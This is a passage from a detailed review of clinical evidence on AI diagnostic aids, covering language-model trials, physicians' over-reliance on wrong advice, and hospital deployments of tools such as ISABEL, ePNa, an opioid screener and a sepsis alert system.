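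The table fits this loosely. The gap is absent or negligible where the tool alone scored below 50% and largest where it scored 92%. Chance may have contributed to that largest gap. The 92% is based on 18 answers to six cases, and the confidence interval for the model's lead over the control group runs from 2 to 30 points. No experiment has varied the prompt, the time and the marking scheme separately. The marking scheme and the way physicians used the chatbot seem to explain Goh's result better than distrust does.

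### Letting the model work alone

The management trial's discussion raises the possibility of letting a model handle certain clinical situations by itself if doctors add nothing to its answers. Goh and colleagues warned in 2024 against reading their result as support for diagnosis without a physician's oversight.

The trials support the proposal less strongly than the 92% suggests. In the management trial, the model alone scored an estimated 0.9 points higher than assisted physicians, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.2 points lower to 9.0 points higher. Everett's trial also found no significant difference. The trials could have missed a difference of several points in either direction, so they do not prove that the doctor added nothing.

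The results for models working alone come from cases that doctors had already investigated and summarised. In the matched tests on written records, models did worse when they had to request the information themselves. To work alone in a clinic, a model would have to gather that information itself.

The proposal covers only some cases, so it needs a rule for choosing them in advance, which an average score cannot provide. A workable rule may exist, because the on-premise hospital agent was more accurate when its repeated answers agreed, but none of these trials with clinicians tested one. The trials were also far too small to show that unsupervised answers would be safe. A model that made no dangerous mistakes on six different cases could still make them in up to 39% of similar cases, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 cases with no dangerous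 mistakes.

The trials' scores did not measure dangerous mistakes, either. In a separate, exploratory rating in the management trial, 7.7% of responses from physicians with GPT-4 and 7.5% from those without it were judged capable of severe harm. In 8% of cases, Everett's physicians scored lower on the final diagnosis and next steps after consulting the model than they had with their own first answers. A fair test of the proposal would select cases by a rule fixed beforehand, randomly assign them to the model alone or to a doctor with the model, and count the harmful answers in each group.

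## Experiments in which the program's advice is wrong

When clinicians consult a program, some change a wrong diagnosis to the right one and others do the reverse. An average score shows only the difference between the two. For example, the net gain of 115 correct lists in Friedman's study does not show that participants dropped the correct diagnosis in 117 cases. A program that led participants to add the correct diagnosis to 120 lists and drop it from five would have had the same average effect but been much safer to use.

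Over-reliance, or automation bias, means following a tool's advice when the advice is wrong. To measure it, researchers need cases where the advice is wrong and an estimate of what the clinician would have answered without it. In some experiments, researchers record each clinician's answer before and after the advice and use the mistakes the tool happens to make. In others, they insert the mistakes deliberately and decide at random who sees them.

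### Two rates instead of one average

Good advice can rescue a clinician only if the clinician was wrong and the tool was right. Bad advice can mislead one only if the clinician was right and the tool was wrong. Each situation has its own rate:

adoption rate = wrong answers changed to the tool's right answer / cases where the clinician was wrong and the tool was right

resistance rate = right answers kept / cases where the clinician was right and the tool was wrong

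A clinician can do well on both adoption and resistance rates only by telling good advice from bad. Copying every suggestion gives an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of 0%, and ignoring the tool gives the reverse.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both rates with CORA, a language-model tool that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages behind its answer. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw CORA's choice and its cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that choice, and then kept or changed their own answer. The errors were CORA's own rather than planted, and the invitation did not mention them.

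| | Right after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 498 | 23 | 521 |
| Wrong before | 110 | 105 | 215 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

Accuracy rose from 70.8% (521 of 736 answers) to 82.6% (608 of 736) with CORA, as 110 wrong answers were corrected and 23 correct answers became wrong. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the corrections may have come from rereading the question.

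The physicians adopted CORA's correct advice in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%) and resisted its wrong advice in 31 of 48 (64.6%). In the other 17 of those 48, they changed a right answer to a wrong one. They did the same in six cases outside the 48, but there CORA's answer was presumably also right, so its advice cannot have misled them.

### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Both rates depended heavily on whether the physician thought that at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer:

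| | A citation seemed to support the answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The fall in resistance from 92% to 34.8% is based on 48 decisions. The 34.8% comes from 23 of them, and if three of those had gone the other way, it would have been 22% or 48%. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 53%. But the interval for the 92% starts at 79%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

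It is less clear that the citations caused it. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so a physician who already found the answer convincing may have read support into a passage that merely covered the right disease. Chanda and colleagues told them to judge the passages separately from the answer, but the physicians may not have done so. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign good, irrelevant or no citations to both right and wrong answers. Chanda and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which even randomly chosen citations raised people's trust in a model's answers, but it measured the trust that non-experts reported, not doctors' decisions.

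The multiple-choice format may exaggerate the harm. Some of the 17 may have been guesses, since a physician who has no idea can still pick the right option by luck. Giving up a guess is a smaller failure than abandoning a diagnosis reached by reasoning.

CORA also ran on Llama-4 Scout, an older open model chosen partly because a hospital could run it on its own computers. CORA was right on 86.4% of the questions eligible for the experiment. GPT-5 with the same retrieval was right on 93.0% of the larger set those questions came from. A stronger model would give physicians roughly half as many wrong answers, but we can't tell from these results whether physicians would resist a larger share of them.

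Physicians also had reason to trust the citations, since CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters saw a supporting citation and on 65.8% of the rest. CORA was often worth following even without apparent support. In 75 such decisions, either CORA or the physician was right and the other wrong, and CORA was right in 50 of them. By not following CORA in these cases, physicians kept 23 right answers but missed 33 corrections. A high resistance rate can therefore reflect general distrust, and a safeguard that raises it may lower overall accuracy.

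### Planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to prompt language models, what they can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes using conventional resources and, if they chose, recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six vignettes. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify*, describes a plan to mix flawed and sound cases in random order, which would keep physicians from learning when to expect an error.

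Three graders, who did not know which group each physician was in, scored the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given some flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the unaltered-advice group and 76.1% in the other group.

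These averages include the three vignettes on which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the adjusted gap on the flawed vignettes was about 28 points. Physicians could also choose whether to consult the model, and about 70% of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on physicians who read the flawed advice was therefore probably larger.

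But the trial compares bad advice with good advice, and no group worked without advice. Suppose that physicians would have scored 75% on the flawed vignettes unaided, that good advice would have raised this to 85%, and that bad advice lowered it to 57%. Then 10 of the 28 points would be the missed benefit of good advice, and 18 would be harm from bad advice. A different unaided score would change this split. The trial shows that these physicians' accuracy depended on the quality of the advice, but this is strong evidence of over-reliance only if they would have done nearly as well with no advice as with good advice. The 14-point difference is also not an estimate of the loss in practice, because a hospital would be unlikely to choose a tool that is wrong in half of all cases.

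In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to receive correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none, with 37 in each group, according to EndoAI (2026). Misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones gave no significant gain. Students given misleading explanations were also not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. The groups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit from correct explanations, and students have less knowledge than practising doctors to help them recognise a plausible error.

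### Sharing an error is not always following it

Researchers sometimes measure over-reliance by how often a clinician's diagnosis matches a tool's wrong one. This overstates the tool's influence, because a misleading case can lead the clinician and the tool to the same wrong diagnosis independently.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes an experiment in which thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose illnesses were hard to diagnose. A tool built on GPT-4o transcribed each conversation and suggested diagnoses. The tool ran in every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions only in a randomly selected subset.

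When doctors could see the tool's wrong diagnosis, their own first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the wrong diagnosis was hidden, theirs still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%). Only the 17-point difference between these rates, not the full 57%, can reflect the influence of the advice. This difference was not statistically significant, so over-reliance could have been anywhere from absent to severe.

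Over the same consultations, the correct diagnosis was among the doctors' top three 62.3% of the time without the tool and 74.6% with it, after adjustment. The gain came from the harder cases. In the easiest quarter, doctors with the tool did worse by 7.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 16.3). This could be another harm hidden by an average, but the comparison favors the unaided doctors because Cusacovich and colleagues defined an easy case as one that the unaided doctors in this same experiment had got right. Those doctors will have got some cases right by luck, so their results on the easy cases overstate their ability. One of the three researchers works for Medsys AI, which makes the tool.

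### Explanations persuade whether or not they are right

An explanation is supposed to let a clinician spot bad reasoning. This works only if explanations of wrong answers are less convincing than explanations of right ones, but a language model can write fluently in favour of either.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, ran an experiment with 257 medical students in Wuhan. The students chose medications for written cases, which is a treatment decision, though the paper often calls it diagnostic. For each case, a student divided 100 points among five options, saw advice from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. GPT-4o was right in about 73% of cases. Some students saw only its recommendation, while others also saw its reasons.

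When GPT-4o was right, students who saw its reasons put 93.7% of their points on the correct drug, compared with 87.4% for those who saw only the recommendation. When it was wrong, students who saw its reasons put 9.4% on the correct drug, compared with 14.3% for those who didn't. The explanations therefore helped by 6.3 percentage points and harmed by 4.9, and because GPT-4o was usually right, they raised the average by 3.3. The explanations mainly harmed students who had started with the right answer. After wrong advice, these students left 35.7% of their points on the correct drug if they saw no reasons and 21.3% if they did.

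Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case included a CT or MRI image and a description averaging 55 words, so the results carry over only partly to tools that read text. One group worked without help. The others received GPT-4's output in one of three formats:

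| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five, with reasons | 65% (first entry) | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis, reasoned step by step | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

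(The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether the explanation itself was sound.)

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. The figures suggest that it did compared with the ranked list, but radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a diagnosis that had little or no explanation. They followed correct advice more often with the reasoning than with such a diagnosis, and they received more of it because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. These two differences could account for much of the gain even if radiologists got no better at catching errors.

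The poor result for ranked lists matters more for diagnostic decision support, which usually produces a ranked list. GPT-4's first entry was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, and in three of those seven the correct diagnosis was further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options stops doctors from thinking of others. That would not explain why doctors passed over a correct diagnosis that was on the list, if they did.

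The radiologists also gave no answer before seeing the advice, so some of the 63% to 80% may be errors they would have made anyway. The three formats failed on different cases. On the cases where all three were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists were right 95.8% of the time with the ranked list and 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning. But a statistical model that adjusted for GPT-4's errors across all the cases still favoured step-by-step reasoning. With only 20 cases, which of these two formats looks better depends on the choice of analysis.

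Two studies summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026) also give little evidence that explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. In one, explanations that contained errors still made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis. In the other, Jabbour and colleagues gave hospital clinicians biased advice about patients with respiratory failure. The advice lowered their accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. That experiment was large (457 clinicians, according to Michigan Engineering), but the explanations concerned chest X-rays, not text.

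### Confidence scores

A tool could instead warn clinicians by showing a probability with each recommendation. Khanna and colleagues gave half of their students a single recommendation and the other half two options with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another.

They report that probabilities made explanations of wrong advice more harmful, because explaining wrong advice lowered students' accuracy by 6.6 points when it came with probabilities and by 3.1 points when it did not. The standard errors are 2.4 and 2.1 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But when GPT-4o was wrong and gave an explanation, students with probabilities were more accurate, putting 11.6% of their points on the correct drug, compared with 7.3% for those without. When it was right, students with probabilities were less accurate, at 91.7% compared with 95.6%. Probabilities seem to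 have made students follow GPT-4o a little less, whether it was right or wrong.

A useful confidence score would be low on the cases that the tool gets wrong. In their mathematical model, Khanna and colleagues assume that the two formats carry the same information and that every recommendation has the same known accuracy of 73%. A student who sees about the same number each time cannot use it to identify the quarter of cases that need extra care. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about scores that separate reliable answers from unreliable ones, such as the agreement between repeated answers that the on-premise hospital agent used.

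### Training, experience and answering first

Qazi's physicians had 20 hours of training and still did worse when the advice was flawed. The training may have partly protected them, but the trial had no untrained physicians to compare them with.

Shorter interventions have done no better. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a 2026 pilot, gave second-year medical students a lecture on the limits of AI before they used a chatbot on cases, but they still did not reliably distinguish the chatbot's helpful influence from its harmful influence. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (2024) tested a step meant to match physicians' trust to a tool's real accuracy, but it did not improve their diagnoses. Physicians who took the step overestimated the tool's accuracy by about 30%, and the procedure gave them no warning that they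 were trusting it too much. Telling them how often the tool had been wrong on similar patients might work better.

Clinical experience seems to offer some protection. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment, apparently on images of skin disease, in which wrong advice with a fluent explanation lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Radiologists reading mammograms did much worse in a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion* reviews. With wrong suggestions, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The radiologists had first seen ten correct suggestions in a row, meant to build their trust. A hospital tool that is nearly always right would build trust in the same way.

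Another proposal is to make clinicians commit to an answer before they see the advice. Chanda's physicians and Khanna's students all did so, and many still abandoned right answers. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so answering first may still reduce over-reliance, even though it doesn't prevent it. Everett compared the two orders but did not plant errors in the advice, so that comparison can't show whether answering first reduces over-reliance on wrong advice. Answering first does give a hospital the record it needs to calculate either rate, whatever its effect on judgement.

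### A better tool and less checking

Clinicians are likely to check a tool less as it improves. Whether this does harm depends on how accurate the tool is on the patients in question.

Take 1,000 cases in which a clinician alone would be right in 700. Suppose that the tool's errors are independent of the clinician's. A clinician who checks the advice adopts 64% of the useful corrections and resists 65% of the wrong advice, close to the rates in Chanda's experiment. One who hardly checks adopts 90% and resists 20%. With a tool that is right 80% of the time, the clinician is wrong and the tool right in 300 × 0.8 = 240 cases, and the reverse holds in 700 × 0.2 = 140. Checking then gives 240 × 0.64 = 154 corrected answers and 140 × 0.35 = 49 spoiled ones. The other rows follow in the same way:

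| Tool is right in | Clinician | Corrected | Spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of cases | checks | 182 | 12 | +170 |
| 95% of cases | hardly checks | 257 | 28 | +229 |
| 80% of cases | checks | 154 | 49 | +105 |
| 80% of cases | hardly checks | 216 | 112 | +104 |
| 50% of cases | checks | 96 | 123 | −27 |
| 50% of cases | hardly checks | 135 | 280 | −145 |

When the tool is right 80% of the time, a clinician who hardly checks its advice has almost the same average accuracy as a careful one but spoils more than twice as many answers. An experiment that reported only average accuracy would miss this. When the tool is right 95% of the time, the clinician who hardly checks is more accurate on average, and spoils fewer answers, than a careful clinician using the 80% tool. More scepticism towards the 95% tool would lose more right answers than it saved, so it would be worthwhile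 only if a spoiled answer did about five times as much harm as a missed correction.

A tool that is right in 95% of all cases may be right in only half of the cases in a smaller group, such as patients with a rare disease or a sparse history. A clinician who has stopped checking because the tool is usually right will probably not start again for those patients. The net loss of right answers would then rise from 27 to 145 for every 1,000 of them, while the hospital's overall figures would still look excellent.

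The assumption that the program's errors are independent of the clinicians' is too simple. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a model trained on text written by people may absorb the habits of thought that mislead clinicians, and recommends that each hospital measure how much the errors overlap on its own cases. Chanda's experiment showed some overlap. By the published counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. If its errors had been independent of the physicians', both would have been wrong in about 27 decisions, but both were wrong in 44. Because of this overlap, CORA's wrong advice could spoil fewer of the physicians' right answers, but its right advice could also correct fewer of their errors.

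The calculation also assumes that the clinician's unaided accuracy stays at 70%, which would be too high if years of relying on a tool eroded skill. Its least certain figures are for how often clinicians check the program's advice. Physicians in an experiment know that someone is scoring their answers, and they have no patients waiting, so they may check more or less often than they would at work. Estimates of checking at work have to come from records of tools in use, such as clinicians' responses to AI Consult's alerts.

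## Studies of text-reading tools in hospital use

Clinicians on a ward have to open a diagnostic program or respond to its alerts while other patients wait. Hospital records show how often they do so, and a few studies have also tracked patients' outcomes.

### General aids that a doctor has to open

INTERNIST-I took too much of its users' time. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, recalls that a consultation took 60 to 90 minutes, including translating the case into the program's vocabulary, typing it in and waiting for the analysis. Only people with an account on a computer at Stanford University could run it. Miller, who had joined the project as a medical student, also came to think that it offered the wrong kind of help, because few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is difficult, and so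 few need a program to take over the whole case.

His team therefore gave up full consultations and built QMR, which ran on an office microcomputer and answered smaller questions in seconds or minutes. A doctor could enter fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, and get a ranked list of 135 possible diagnoses, with heart valve infection first.

A QMR consultation service for junior doctors in a university's internal medicine programme handled 31 eligible cases in eight weeks, according to a 1989 report. The consultation added a diagnosis to the doctors' list in 14 cases and changed the list's order in seven others. Doctors said they would order an extra laboratory test in ten cases and drop one in one case. They rated the service helpful for managing the patient in 81% of cases.

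These results show that doctors changed their plans, but the changes weren't necessarily improvements, because an added diagnosis can be wrong and an extra test can be unnecessary. As in Friedman's experiment, a second look at the case could also have produced some of the changes. The service also didn't test whether busy doctors would use QMR unprompted, because it gave them the program's advice as a consultant would, according to *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice*.

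ISABEL did not require coded findings. Its users typed the findings in their own words, and software matched these to written descriptions of diseases. Between December 2002 and April 2003, junior doctors at four English children's assessment units could consult it whenever they felt unsure of a diagnosis. They tried to do so 595 times, or for 8.6% of eligible patients, but most attempts failed:

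| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Hospital D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients | 2,201 | 1,383 | 1,405 | 1,914 | 6,903 |
| Attempts to open ISABEL | 338 | 118 | 52 | 87 | 595 |
| Doctor recorded the case | 47 | 26 | 45 | 59 | 177 |
| Doctor also recorded a decision after the advice | 30 | 25 | 20 | 50 | 125 |
| Computers in the unit | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

The documented causes were that doctors lacked internet passwords, connections were slow, and there were too few computers where doctors saw patients. The study's version of ISABEL added another obstacle by making doctors enter their own diagnoses and plans before they could see any advice. These problems had little to do with the quality of the suggestions. The number of computers can't be the whole explanation, since hospital C had only one and most attempts there succeeded. Some of hospital A's 338 attempts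 were probably repeat tries by the same doctors.

Few doctors used ISABEL often, even among those who managed to access it. Of 80 doctors, 63 recorded at least one case, with an average of two each over the five months. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated it 1.6 for usefulness in managing patients and 2.4 for educational value.

For the 104 cases with medical records available, consultant paediatricians listed the diagnoses that a safe workup had to include, without seeing what the junior doctors had decided. By this standard, 47 workups (45.2%) were unsafe before the doctor saw ISABEL's advice and 34 (32.7%) afterwards. The least experienced doctors accounted for 11 of the 13 improvements. In five more cases, ISABEL displayed a diagnosis missing from the workup, but the doctor ignored it.

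The safety measure favours any tool that makes doctors' lists longer, because a workup becomes safe when the doctor adds a missing diagnosis and can become unsafe only if the doctor deletes one. The average list grew from 2.2 diagnoses to 3.2, but the doctors ordered few extra tests (an average of 2.9 per patient, up from 2.7), and the paediatricians judged none of the additions harmful.

The researchers attribute the improvement to the advice because every added diagnosis was on ISABEL's list. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a list of ten plausible conditions will often include one the doctor was about to think of anyway. A stricter test was whether doctors added the diagnosis eventually recorded at discharge, and the advice led them to do so in only three of the 104 cases. Two of the researchers later held shares in the company that sells ISABEL.

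More recently, *Cracking the code* compared ISABEL with specialists' case conferences on patients who might have rare diseases. It concluded that the tool can help when a clinician filters the input, but may not yet be fully effective by itself. Users no longer need a special vocabulary, but they still have to decide which findings matter.

### Before and after, or one group of hospitals at a time

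The QMR and ISABEL studies compared each doctor's decisions before and after the doctor saw the advice. When a tool runs across a whole hospital, researchers usually compare patients treated before the hospital switched it on with patients treated afterwards. Many other things can change between the two periods. Infections may be milder in the second period, or the hospital may hire more nurses. A hospital may also adopt a tool after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better without it.

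The tool can change which patients the researchers count. If it leads doctors to record pneumonia in patients with milder illness, the death rate among patients with recorded pneumonia will fall even if the tool prevents no deaths.

Researchers can account for changes that affect every hospital by including similar hospitals that don't adopt the tool. If the death rate falls from 9% to 6% in hospitals that adopt it and from 9% to 7% in the comparison hospitals, the estimated effect is the difference between the two falls, one percentage point instead of three. *Clinical Impact of the BIOFIRE® FILMARRAY® Pneumonia Panel* used this method to study a laboratory test, matching 18 Veterans Affairs hospitals that had adopted it with 18 that had not. The method works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the new test.

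In a stepped rollout, hospitals start using the tool at different times until all of them have it. During the rollout, researchers can compare patients from the same season at hospitals with and without the tool. Ideally, they draw the order at random, because otherwise the most eager or best-prepared hospitals may go first, and their patients may do better for other reasons. Even with a random order, researchers can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of training introduced with it.

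### Pneumonia support in sixteen Utah hospitals

Intermountain Healthcare, a hospital group in Utah, built a tool called ePNa for emergency patients who may have pneumonia. It uses vital signs, laboratory results and the chest X-ray report to help the doctor judge how likely pneumonia is, how dangerous the illness is, whether the patient can go home, and which tests and antibiotics to order.

Dean, Vines and colleagues (2022), in *A Pragmatic, Stepped-Wedge, Cluster-controlled Clinical Trial*, describe how Intermountain introduced ePNa in 16 community hospitals between December 2017 and November 2018, switching it on in six groups, two months apart. The order was not random. Hospitals that had been the comparison in an earlier study had priority, because deaths had been lower where ePNa was in use. Several of the researchers, including Dean, had helped to develop the tool.

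| | Before ePNa | After ePNa |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 4,536 | 2,312 |
| Median age | 68 | 63 |
| Average risk of death, predicted by a standard severity score | 7% | 4% |
| Chronic heart disease | 35% | 27% |
| Antibiotics in line with guidelines | 83.5% | 90.2% |
| Average time to first antibiotic | 159 minutes | 151 minutes |
| Sent home from the emergency department | 29.2% | 46.9% |
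| Sent to intensive care | 13.5% | 6.1% |
| Died within 30 days | 8.6% | 4.8% |

Deaths fell partly because patients were younger and less ill after the rollout. Dean and colleagues calculated that the differences they could measure would have lowered the death rate by 1.4 percentage points, but it fell by 3.8. ePNa or something they didn't measure could explain the remaining 2.4 points. In their main analysis, which adjusted for severity, the odds of death were 38% lower after the rollout (odds ratio 0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.79).

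Patients who differed this much in measured ways may also have differed in ways the study didn't measure. Dean and colleagues suggest that Utah's young and growing population may explain the drop in age, but growth of 2% a year could hardly make the typical pneumonia patient five years younger so quickly. They also suggest that the viruses and bacteria in circulation may have changed. This is more plausible, but such a change could also have affected how deadly pneumonia was.

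The analysis also made less use of the stepped design than it could have. The published model accounts for time only by whether the patient came before or after the rollout and whether it was winter, so a gradual improvement in care between 2016 and 2019 could be mistaken for an effect of ePNa. When the researchers used only the six months on either side of each launch, the odds ratio was 0.64 (0.44 to 0.93), almost the same as in the full analysis. This is some evidence against a slow trend, which should have had less effect over the shorter period.

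Better antibiotic choices are unlikely to account for the whole 2.4-point fall in deaths. About seven more patients in every 100 received antibiotics in line with guidelines. To prevent 2.4 deaths per 100 patients, the change would have had to save more than a third of those seven, although only 8.6% of patients died before the rollout. Patients also received antibiotics about eight minutes earlier on average, which seems too little to explain the rest. Dean and colleagues suggest that some lower-risk patients may do better at home than in hospital, and on a ward than in intensive care, because hospital treatment has its own risks.

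Training may also have helped. Local champions encouraged staff to use ePNa, and researchers audited its use and gave feedback. *Non-antimicrobial interventions in recovery from community-acquired pneumonia in adults* discusses this trial alongside a British study of 16,201 patients at eight hospitals, where the crude death rate also fell over three years after the hospitals introduced seven standard care measures. A well-run campaign to follow pneumonia guidelines might therefore produce some of the benefit without diagnostic software.

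Doctors used ePNa for 67% of eligible patients overall, but for only 36% in the ten smaller rural hospitals. Relias Media's *Decision Support Tool Boosts Outcomes for ED Patients with Pneumonia* attributes the tool's poor fit with how those hospitals worked partly to its last step, a set of orders for an emergency physician.

After the rollout, more patients went home even when ePNa's rules called for hospital admission (24.2%, up from 15.1%). Of the patients sent home against those rules, 7.2% died within 30 days, compared with 0.46% of those whose treatment at home fitted the rules. The first group was more seriously ill, so the gap doesn't prove that going home caused the deaths. Dean reviewed the notes of 52 of these patients and found that doctors had used ePNa for only ten, and that 20 patients had reportedly refused a recommended admission, which better software might not change.

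The trial can't show what reading the X-ray reports contributed, because Intermountain switched on the whole tool at once. It also can't show how often ePNa was right about pneumonia, because the researchers included only patients with pneumonia on a scan and a pneumonia code at discharge. Someone like the Swiss patient, whose suspected pneumonia turned out to be clots in the lungs, would not have been in the study. The trial is therefore much weaker evidence about diagnosis than about the care of people who had pneumonia.

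Testing of ePNa has begun outside Intermountain. Veeva's *Pilot Deployment of ePNa Into Epic EHR*, a registry entry, describes a study of 6,917 patients at two hospitals in Tennessee's Vanderbilt system. The study has a single group and no random assignment, so it could show whether the tool works with another records system but would not resolve most of the doubts about cause and effect.

### An opioid alert that clinicians mostly dismissed

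Researchers built a screening tool for the University of Wisconsin's hospital to find patients at risk of opioid use disorder, an addiction that doctors often miss when they admit someone for another illness. The tool uses only the patient's clinical notes, which software converts into standard medical concepts. A neural network trained on more than 35,000 hospital stays then uses those concepts to estimate the patient's risk. If the estimate passes 5%, clinicians see an alert recommending a consultation with an addiction specialist whenever they open the patient's chart.

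*Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2024) compared March to October 2023, when the screener was running, with the same months of 2021 and 2022. Matching the months removes seasonal differences but not other changes over time. The comparison covered 51,760 hospital stays.

The screener raised 4,328 alerts for 157 hospital stays. The median was ten alerts per stay, and a quarter of the stays had 23 or more. Clinicians ordered a consultation through the alert in 34 stays, or about one in five, which amounts to one stay with an order for every 127 alerts.

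Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss alerts automatically after seeing too many that need no action. The Wisconsin figures are consistent with this but don't prove it. Clinicians gave no reason for 90.6% of their dismissals. Some had good grounds for dismissing an alert, since it appeared to any inpatient staff member who opened the chart, including those not in charge of the patient. If each alert took five seconds to dismiss, all 4,328 would have taken only about six hours over eight months. The larger harm may be that staff learn to click alerts away, including those from other tools.

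Before the hospital-wide launch, the team surveyed clinicians who had seen the alert. All six who replied called it helpful and said it did not disrupt their work. Six self-selected replies are weak evidence of how clinicians across the hospital would respond.

Afshar and colleagues say that most reasons for dismissal were unrelated to the model's accuracy. But fewer than a tenth of the dismissals came with a reason, and the most common reason was that the alert seemed inappropriate. The preprint does not report the positive predictive value during the rollout, so it is unclear how many of the 157 stays involved a patient with the disorder.

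The study's main result was that addiction consultations did not become less frequent. They took place in 1.35% of hospital stays before the screener's launch and 1.51% after it, a difference that could be due to chance. Afshar and colleagues conclude that the screener worked as well as referrals by clinicians. The comparison can't show this, because clinicians kept making their own referrals throughout, and only 34 of the 267 consultations in the later period came through the alert. The rate would also have stayed about the same if the screener had been useless and everyone had ignored it.

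Among patients who had a consultation, the share who returned to hospital within 30 days fell from 13.7% before the launch to 7.9% after it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.91), and the researchers estimate that 15.6 readmissions were avoided.

The consultations ordered from the alert can't have prevented that many readmissions. At the earlier rate, 34 patients would have had about five readmissions in total. Even if the alert had prevented all five, something else would have to account for more than ten others. Afshar and colleagues suggest that repeated alerts reminded clinicians of the addiction service, and so may have led them to order consultations in the usual way. But the share of patients receiving medication for opioid addiction did not rise, which is somewhat at odds with this explanation. A change in which patients were seeing the specialists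 could also explain the result.

The University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health's press account, *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment*, says that patients referred through the screener had 47% lower odds of readmission than patients referred by clinicians. But in the preprint, the 47% comes from comparing everyone who had a consultation after the launch with everyone who had one before it. Most patients in the later group had not been referred through the alert.

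The cost-effectiveness estimate depends on the same assumption. Afshar and colleagues divided running costs of $106,100 by 15.6 avoided readmissions to get about $6,800 per avoided readmission, well below the $16,300 they cite as the average cost of a readmission. If the alert prevented only five readmissions, avoiding each one cost more than $21,000. Neither figure includes the $355,700 spent on building and launching the screener.

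### Sepsis alerts that nobody saw

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can look like heart failure, a blood clot or many other conditions. The University of California San Diego already used a program called COMPOSER to predict sepsis from vital signs, laboratory results and other coded data. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 test of a version that also reads notes.

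COMPOSER-LLM uses the notes only when the coded data leave doubt. Every hour, COMPOSER gives each emergency patient a risk score between 0 and 1. Above 0.75, it raises an alert without consulting the text. Between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model named Mixtral 8x7B searches the notes for signs such as confusion, fever or fluid in the lungs. A separate calculator then uses these signs to rank 19 conditions, including sepsis:

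score for a condition = how common it is × probability of the first sign in that condition × probability of the second sign × …

If a sign is three times as common in sepsis as in heart failure, finding it triples the score for sepsis relative to heart failure. The system issues an alert if severe sepsis ranks among the top five conditions and the language model has also found a suspicion of bacterial infection in the notes.

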